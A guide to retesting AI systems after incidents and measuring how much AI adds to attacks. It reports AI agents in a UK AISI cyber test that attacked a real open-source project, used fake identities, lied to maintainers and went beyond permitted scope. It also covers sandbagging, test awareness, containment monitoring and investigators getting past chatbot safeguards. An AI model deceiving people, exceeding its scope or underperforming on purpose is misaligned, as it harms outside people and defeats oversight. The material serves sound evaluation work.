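| Safeguards | Would the usual protections have stopped it? | Switch GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking back on |
| Tools | Did the system need this access? | Give each agent its own package server, so that agents cannot share messages |
| Instructions | Did the wording leave room for the behaviour? | State that other companies' systems are off limits |
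| Number of attempts | Would fewer agents or less time have been enough? | Launch ten agents instead of tens of thousands |
| Task | Did an impossible assignment push agents towards cheating? | Use only targets that an expert has already broken into |

Changing one condition at a time can mislead testers when a behaviour depends on more than one condition. Suppose agents attack outsiders only when they have both internet access and an impossible task. Removing either one ends the behaviour, so each looks like the whole cause. If a shared server and open internet access are each enough for agents to exchange messages, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Testers who suspect such a combination have to change both conditions together.

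### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Investigators usually need to run the tests both with safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, and with safeguards on, to measure what someone could get out of the system as the developer offered it.

In the earlier example, an office worker used a chatbot to break into a hospital's booking system. Investigators can test the chatbot on the same task with its filters on and off. If it can do the work with the filters off but refuses every time with them on, it has the capability, and investigators should ask how he got past the filters or whether they were working that day. If it does the work in both conditions, the filters were no obstacle. If it fails in both, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. If it succeeds only with the filters on, the cause is probably chance or an error in the set-up.

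The configuration in which an incident occurred isn't always the public one. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a faithful retest starts with the filters off and then turns them on as a variation. Runs without the filters are relevant to what the model did in the incident, though a developer may fairly object that they don't show what users of its product could do.

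### The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to break into. AISI ran seven models on them between 25 and 28 July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to get through the network and retrieve a flag as proof.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were forbidden to attack, but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

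On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The agent, which was running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, searched the internet for words connected with its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others would install. It invented identities to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers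 in UK cyber test*. A maintainer refused the code. A timeline reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the sequence lasted about a day and a half.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by agents running on Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the agent used outside accounts and services to look for a way into the simulated network. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, though it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

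AISI named several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also not told the agents not to deceive people online, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. But some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior.

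Both developers pointed out that the test did not reflect their public products. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that Anthropic called the conditions deliberately permissive. That is correct, but developers use similar conditions in their own tests.

### What 122 runs can support

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That may be fair for the 122 runs taken together, but 112 of them stayed within bounds under broadly similar conditions. An assessor has to look at each model separately to conclude more than that.

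Of AISI's 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 used the other five models. All 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and Sol, in ten runs. One of those runs used Sol, so the other nine used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to about 7% |

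The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For the two named models, it comes from the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples. The five models had no affected runs, so a simpler calculation is enough. A group with a true rate of 7% would still get through 44 runs without an incident about 4% of the time, so only rates much above 7% are implausible. This applies to the five models as a group. If they shared the runs about equally, each had only about nine, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a rate of more than a quarter.

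If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same rate, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, provided the runs were independent.

A low rate per attempt can still make an incident likely. If the chance of an incident in one attempt is *p*, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. The chance of avoiding one in all of *N* independent attempts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one incident is:

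1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For Sol, *p* is 1/35, or about 3%, so the formula gives about a 94% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small. Using the two ends of Sol's interval for *p*, the chance ranges from about 40% to near certainty.

The same formula shows how hard it can be to reproduce a rare event. In a separate case described below, agents went out of bounds in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 100 runs, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce such an event in 100 runs is therefore almost no evidence that it didn't happen.

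The one in 35 calculated for Sol is not a rate for Sol working alone, because the agents in AISI's test weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Without that agent, Sol might have had no affected runs, or it might have found another way.

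Dependence between attempts can make the formula's answer too high or too low. If agents succeed or fail together because they face the same obstacle, 100 attempts may provide little more information than one. If each agent leaves something useful for the next, later attempts become more likely to succeed. In both cases, the intervals in the table are too narrow. In a retest, testers should wipe everything between runs, including accounts on outside services, and, as a separate condition, test agents that can share information.

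### Replaying the attack from a saved point

A full run can take more than a day and may never reach the step investigators care about. Testers can instead start many new runs from a point shortly before that step in the original transcript.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed the attack on the open-source project from points before the attack began. From one of these points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the original agent's behavior was not a fluke and that the choice of model mattered.

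The 83% is consistent with the 21% from the full runs because it applies only to a model that has already reached that point. The chance of this attack in a fresh run is 83% multiplied by the chance of reaching that point, which may be small. The comparison with other models also needs some care, because they were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written and might never have reached that point themselves.

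AISI used a similar method to change one fact at a time. When a run gets too long for a model to take in, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the agent's work so far, then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. In other runs, AISI asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, and it often agreed that it would but attacked anyway.

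The experiment changed what Mythos 5 was told about its targets, but in its reasoning the model often wrongly decided that they were simulated. The results therefore don't show that it knowingly harms people. They are still worrying in practice, since an operator cannot count on stopping such a model by telling it that a target is real.

### The September test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested whether newer models would behave similarly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model wrote the tools' responses, so the models being tested could not reach any real systems.

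The team generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times with the anti-hacking filters turned off. Most scenarios began with a compaction summary, so the model started in the middle of a long and frustrating task. The summaries suggested next steps, but never a supply-chain attack.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. These rates are lower bounds for the test, because some runs used up their budget while stuck at an earlier stage, such as creating a false identity.

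In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour, Astra took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added one line to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," the count fell to 4 of 49. In July, the agents had received no clear rule about the internet, and this result suggests that such a rule might have prevented much of the trouble, at least with a model like Astra. The four remaining cases show that a rule alone is not enough.

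In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval. A company that runs agents unattended might want to change the reply, which is a standard setting in the software AISI used.

Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out attacks, so the 29.2% for Astra is not the rate at which it attacks people in ordinary use. Sol's actions in July did not include a supply-chain attack, so its 6.3% in this test does not confirm its 3% from July. The results also do not show that the attacks would have worked, because an AI model played the maintainers who accepted or rejected the code, whereas in July a real maintainer refused it. The test measures propensity and, to a lesser extent, technical skill, but provides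 little evidence about the ability to fool a person.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company's safety overview describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One test simulated more than 54,000 tasks like those OpenAI's staff give its programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol.

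Both results can be right, because Astra may be more careful than Sol in everyday programming but more ruthless after failing several times at a hard task. The relevant test for an investigator is the one that most resembles the incident, which would be AISI's if the incident was an attack during a hacking exercise.

### Why the version matters, and why ten runs are too few

Two models with the same name can differ in capability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers AISI's tests of an Anthropic model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same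 model a month later, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

If an incident had involved the April version, a retest of the May version could overstate what the model was able to do at the time. But these results do not show how large that error would be, or even that the May version is better at this task. The 95% interval is 11 to 60% for the April version's 3 successes in 10 runs, and 31 to 83% for the May version's 6 in 10. If two equally capable versions had 10 runs each and nine successes between them, their scores would differ by at least three in more than a third of cases. Testers would need about 40 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

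Other evidence does suggest an improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

Counting completed steps gives more information from each run with little extra effort. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps across successful and failed attempts. The step count is often more useful to an investigator than the pass rate, because the incident may have required only the first 15 steps.

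A small sample is enough to show a very large difference. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. But 12 successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so an investigator shouldn't describe the model as certain to succeed.

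Even a result this clear depends on the set-up. A routing error gave the models a better starting position inside the network than AISI had intended. The range also had no security staff watching and responding (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A company with a good security team could not conclude from this result that the models would get through its network unnoticed.

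### How a test can give the wrong answer

Weak elicitation, usually caused by too small a budget, makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that raising the compute limit changes how difficult a task agents can solve, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. The clearest sign of this error is a success rate that is still rising when the budget runs out. Transcripts also help, since they show whether an agent was stuck or making steady progress when time ran out.

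Longer tests can still miss worrying behaviour. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Investigators should therefore ask for records of ordinary internal use as well as test results.

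Testers can also elicit too much when a retest is meant to explain a past incident. A specialist who spends a month improving the model's tools may discover a capability that nobody could have used at the time of the incident.

A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to detect than a small budget because the transcript may look like a genuine failure. One sign is an odd pattern of results, such as a model writing excellent network software but failing simple exercises once they involve an attack. Testers can also briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions. If its score rises much more than so little training should explain, it probably had the ability already. None of these signs is conclusive, since a model may have seen few examples of attacks. AISI has compared ten detection methods in an exercise where testers had to identify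 the sandbagging models.

A model that knows it is being tested can produce distorted results even if its skills are unchanged. It may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Souly and colleagues think the second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. It is difficult to keep a model from realising that it is in a test. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the name of the organisation and inferred who was operating it.

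Testers can look in a model's reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, but the reasoning may be inconsistent. During the July incident, the Mythos 5 agent wrote that it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", then apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise. It is better to vary how realistic the simulation is and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model attacks just as often when the simulation has no obvious flaws, awareness of being tested is a less convincing explanation for the attacks.

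An impossible task can mislead testers about both capability and propensity. Failing it gives no evidence about the model's skill, because nobody could have succeeded, and the lack of a permitted solution may push the model towards forbidden ones. A task may be impossible if no model ever passes it by the intended route. To prevent this, a person, or a script with the answer built in, should solve each task in the final set-up before the first run. This step is simple but easy to skip, and AISI is now adding checks of this kind. When testers find a faulty task afterwards, they should report the affected runs separately rather than discard them, because those runs are evidence of how the model behaves when it can't succeed by permitted means.

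Finally, the result can depend on how testers score the runs. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon are an extreme example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring. Success rates may fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in scoring can greatly change the task length at which they cross 50%.

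Investigators often have to choose how to score runs in which the model cheated, and AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking skills. Suppose that a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheated runs count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% (40 of 80) if they are left out. Cheated runs should count as successes if investigators want to know whether a system could reach a goal by any means, since a real attacker doesn't care about the rules of an exercise, but not if they want to know whether it has one particular skill.

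The July numbers also depend on a scoring choice. The nine affected Mythos 5 runs range from minor misuse of outside services to the attack on the open-source project. Counting only the run with that attack would give 1 of 43, or about 2%, which is no higher than Sol's rate. An assessor can check for this problem by asking for the individual results and rescoring them under another reasonable rule. If the conclusion changes, the report should give both versions.

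### Containing the retest

A retest can cause another incident, because testers recreate the conditions in which the system did harm, often with safeguards off, and repeat the test dozens or hundreds of times.

A test environment may be connected to the internet even when the model has been told it isn't. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a fictional firm. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's name matched a real web address and that internet access was on by mistake. In a few runs, models attacked the real site. Anthropic says its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

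These cases are hard to catch as they happen. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help because nearly everything in a hacking test looks like an attack. Monitoring has to be specific to the test, with a list of permitted addresses and an automatic stop when an agent tries to reach any other. General security monitoring discovered AISI's July agents after the fact. AISI is now building tools that monitor an evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside its scope.

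Containment makes tests less realistic. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some tests, because real attackers use the internet. AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, and kept it off for Zero Energy. Testers can recover some realism by copying the tools and documents an agent might need into the closed network beforehand. They can also simulate the people involved in some steps, as in the September test, though this cannot show whether a real person would have fallen for the deception.

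Testers should also remove any working credentials from the old files before restoring an incident environment, since the agent being tested may find them as easily as the first one did. Before every run, they should check that nobody has registered the name of a fictional target since the last run.

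## Measuring what the AI added to other means

Suppose a retest confirms that a chatbot could do everything the logs show it did for the office worker who shut down a hospital's booking system. He still may not have needed its help, because he had some programming experience, free hacking tools come with manuals, and he could have used another chatbot. To find out what the AI added, investigators have to estimate how likely he was to succeed without it.

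The AI system's contribution is the difference between what a person could do with it and what the same person could do with the best alternative, given the same goal and the same amount of time. If someone used the system to attack a hospital, investigators can't observe how the attack would have gone with the alternative, so they have to estimate that from other evidence.

Changing any part of the comparison can change how much the AI appears to have added. A chatbot might add little for a professional security tester because he already knows the work, or for someone who has never programmed because he can't follow its advice. The time available also matters, since a person with a year to spare can learn things from manuals that he couldn't learn in an afternoon.

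### Choosing the alternative

The main alternatives to the AI system are search engines, manuals, other AI models and hired help. The most capable alternative isn't always realistic. A hired expert can do more than most chatbots but costs money and may go to the police. A question on a hacking forum might get an answer within an hour or not at all.

If three chatbots would all have given the office worker the same help, each developer can truthfully say that he would have succeeded without its product. Investigators who accepted this from all three would conclude that no chatbot mattered, even if he could never have succeeded with a search engine. They should therefore report two comparisons, one with the best means that do not include AI and one with the best other model he could have used. The first helps assess what AI contributed to the harm, and the second helps assess whether restricting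 this product would have prevented it.

A suspect's history sometimes provides unusually direct evidence of uplift. For example, his browser might show two months of failed attempts with manuals, followed by success a day after he first opened the chatbot. This isn't conclusive, since he may have learned a lot in those two months.

### Marginal risk and the reply to it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this kind of comparison central to the debate about AI models that anyone can download. They call the risk that a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk, and they propose six steps for assessing it:

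1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models, and that earlier studies reached different conclusions partly because they covered different steps of the framework. The framework is about risk to society, but its first four steps also apply to a single incident with few changes.

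The argument is a good defence against blaming AI for everything that passes through it. It does not show that a chatbot adds nothing if its facts are already public, though people sometimes shorten it to that claim. A person can fail with public facts because finding them takes too long, he doesn't know which ones apply to his situation, or something goes wrong and he can't tell why. An AI system may help with all of these problems.

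David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, described such help after testing a chatbot's knowledge of biological weapons. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, as quoted in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A search engine is much less useful to someone who does not know what to look for. But Relman's expertise means he could recognise a good suggestion and would know what to do with it, so his experience is stronger evidence that the chatbot can volunteer relevant ideas than that a beginner could use them.

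Both sides can accept the same comparison, because it holds the time and the person constant. If the AI's speed or tailored advice matters, people who use it should succeed more often within the time they have. The two sides disagree about whether AI users do succeed more often, and settling that requires evidence about how people perform.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

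In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) released the results of tests in which its staff posed as ordinary users of four chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because survey and web traffic data showed they were widely used. It randomly assigned two of them to a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators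 ran the experiment once with each platform.

The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted answers and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with well-known techniques. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which platform produced which plan.

GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. It found them largely viable, with some errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions a wrong date for an event, inaccurate maps and physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked. GAO also modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. The checks therefore support the claim that the information was useful for planning,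 but they do not establish that anyone could have carried out the attacks.

GAO had no comparison group of similar investigators planning the same attacks in 12 hours with a search engine, so nobody knows what such a group would have produced.

### The companies' objections

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no measure of uplift without a baseline. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms.

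That reply is partly fair. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, and GAO answered that. But in its report GAO also claims that AI sped up planning, which it said it had not set out to measure. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the details were "not novel", but that plans which could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. The claim about speed may well be true, but the tests measured only how long planning took with AI.

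OpenAI's main objection was that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. According to MeriTalk, the investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. GAO pointed OpenAI to more information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

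GAO's method was realistic because real attackers also combine sources, but it makes the plans poor evidence of how much the chatbots added. A professional investigator may know better than an angry teenager which questions to ask and which answers to discard. GAO could have reduced this problem by recording whether each element of a plan came from the chatbot, the investigator or another source.

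In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards. The request is reasonable if GAO can share the detail privately, because publishing the prompts would help others repeat the tests for harmful purposes.

### OpenAI's replay of 325 responses

OpenAI told reporters that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). To support the claim that its safeguards had improved, OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but GAO's report contains no independent check of this. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and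 said Astra refused the prompts behind them.

The share of bad responses is a poor measure here, even when it is as low as three out of 325, or less than 1%. An attacker can ignore 300 refusals if the remaining answers contain what he needs. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a similar count from a company he did not name. The company had classified about a third of more than 300 prompts as benign, a third as refused and a third as redirected to something less harmful. FedScoop reports that Walsh answered that the investigators had got the information they were after anyway.

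The replay also used a fixed list of old requests. When a chatbot refused GAO's investigators, they tried something else, and they would presumably have done the same with Astra. OpenAI's result suggests that the newer model would have blocked many of those requests, but only new attempts by a determined person could show whether it would have stopped the investigators. Because the replay compares two versions of ChatGPT, it also doesn't address Anthropic's question of what chatbots add to a search engine.

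### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on that question comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Most earlier human studies tested planning on paper, and the few done in a laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer.

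The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type often used in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

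The AI group could switch freely between the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants using the ordinary public versions might have received less help.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the AI more than doubling people's chances or cutting them by three quarters. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

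On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended regularly. AI users also got further in general. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet users completed the step.

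Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that the AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated chance of any benefit was about 86%. Because the researchers decided on this analysis only afterwards, it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the two results suggest that the AI probably helped somewhat, and that a tenfold improvement on such tasks is very unlikely for these models and these users.

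The participants' own experience fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. During the trial, AI users came to think the AI had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. An assessor should therefore be careful with a suspect's statement that he could never have done it without the chatbot, or that he could easily have done it without one.

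No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared. The 1.4-fold estimate is better evidence about an incident in 2025 than about one in late 2026. Using it for the later incident means assuming that neither the models nor people's skill at using them has changed enough to matter, which is hard to defend.

### The share of successes attributable to the AI

Investigators often ask how likely it is that someone who used the AI and succeeded would have failed without it. They can estimate this from a ratio of success rates.

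Let *R* be the success rate with the AI divided by the success rate without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed without the AI, and *R* is 1.4. Then 14 out of 100 succeed with it. Ten of those would have succeeded anyway, so the AI accounts for the other four, and 4 out of 14 is 29%. In general, if the success rate without the AI is *p*, the rate with it is *Rp*, and the share attributable to the AI is

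(*Rp* − *p*) / *Rp* = 1 − 1/*R*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate, for example, what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. The table applies it to several ratios, assuming that 10 of every 100 people succeed without the AI.

| *R* | Successes per 100 with the AI | Share attributable to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the trial's range) | 7.4 | No net contribution |
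| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 1.4 (the trial's estimate for a typical task) | 14 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 2.62 (upper end) | 26.2 | 62% |

The trial's range runs from no net contribution by the AI to almost two thirds of all successes. Whether a share of, say, 29% is enough for a finding depends on the standard of proof.

The formula assumes that the people with and without the AI were otherwise alike. A randomised trial justifies this assumption, but a comparison of real chatbot users with everyone else does not, because people who turn to a chatbot for help with an attack may be more determined or less skilled than those who don't.

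The formula also assumes that the AI never causes anyone to fail. In the example, suppose wrong advice from the AI ruins the attempts of three of the ten people who would have succeeded alone. If 14 people still succeed with the AI, only seven of them would have done so anyway, so the AI accounts for half of the successes rather than 29%. The formula then gives only a minimum for the AI's share. This is a realistic concern because the models in the trial often suggested the wrong materials.

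A trial's time limit can also push the estimate in the other direction, making the AI's contribution look too large. If someone finishes in week seven with the AI but would have finished in week nine without it, an eight-week trial counts his success as one the AI made possible. That is correct for an attacker who had to finish within the eight weeks, but if he could have waited, the AI only brought the attack forward by two weeks.

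Finally, the suspect has to resemble the participants, and his task has to resemble theirs. The ratio depends heavily on how hard the task is without AI. If 95 out of 100 people can find a piece of information with a search engine, even a perfect chatbot can raise the rate only to 100, so *R* cannot exceed about 1.05 and the attributable share cannot exceed 5%. This is the best argument OpenAI could make about simple questions in the Florida case. It would be much weaker if the logs showed ChatGPT solving a problem that most people in the suspect's position could not.

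Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign doesn't measure how much the AI added to what the attackers could have done without it.

### Why gains on single tasks do not multiply

Most threat paths have several steps. The gains at each step can be multiplied only if everyone has the same chance at each step and success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. Under those conditions, if the AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at each of three steps, the gain for the whole path is 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7-fold, and the attributable share is 64%.

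Differences in people's skill can change the answer a great deal. For example, 20 of 100 people might be skilled enough to complete every step with or without the AI, while the other 80 complete each step 25% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the AI.

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete any one step | 40 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 1.4 |
| Complete all three steps | about 21 of 100 | about 27 of 100 | about 1.3 |

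Most people who finish all three steps are skilled and did not need the AI. The gain for the whole path is therefore only about 1.3, and the attributable share is 22%, about a third of what multiplication gives.

The laboratory trial shows the same pattern. The statistical model, which allows for differences in skill, estimated a 1.42-fold gain for a typical task but only a 1.32-fold gain (range 0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks. The 1.32-fold gain gives an attributable share of 24%.

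Investigators can correctly multiply the gains from separate steps only if each gain was measured among people who had already completed the earlier steps. Few studies report gains measured this way. It is usually better to measure the whole path, even with fewer participants, or to look only at the step where the suspect seems to have been stuck.

### Choosing a design

Investigators rarely have the time or money for an eight-week trial, and they can learn a lot from cheaper methods. The table's cost and speed ratings are rough.

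| Design | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | High | Months | Few participants succeed at hard tasks, and newer models may appear before the results do |
| Expert panel | Moderate | Days to weeks | Experts may misjudge what a beginner could do |
| Replay of the user's actual conversation | Low, if the logs and model survive | Hours to days | It shows what the AI would answer, but not what the user could do with the answer |
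| Model-only test | Low | Hours to days | No human user takes part, and usually nobody tests the alternatives |

In one model-only test, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *Happy (and safe) shooting!*. The result is worrying evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the chatbots added to other means, because the helpful responses may have contained anything from a street map to advice a boy could not have found elsewhere.

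An expert panel can make a first estimate of what the AI added by going through the logs and judging, for each answer, how long someone with the suspect's background would have needed to find the same thing by other means. The experts already know that the attack succeeded, which may make every step look easier than it was. One remedy is to give a person of similar background the suspect's goal, a search engine and as many hours as the suspect had, before anyone on the panel reads the chatbot's replies. If the task has a harmless version, this test is easy to run and gives the panel a result to check its estimates against.

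A replay works best for comparing the chatbot with other AI models. Investigators send the user's messages to the models he could have used at the time, and experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If a free model that anyone could download does as well, the chatbot probably added little to what other AI systems offered.

The replay should proceed one message at a time, with the original conversation up to that point as the history. Otherwise the user's second message may not make sense after another model's first answer. As in Anthropic's replays of the July attack, the other models then start from work they did not do, so a failure is more informative than a success.

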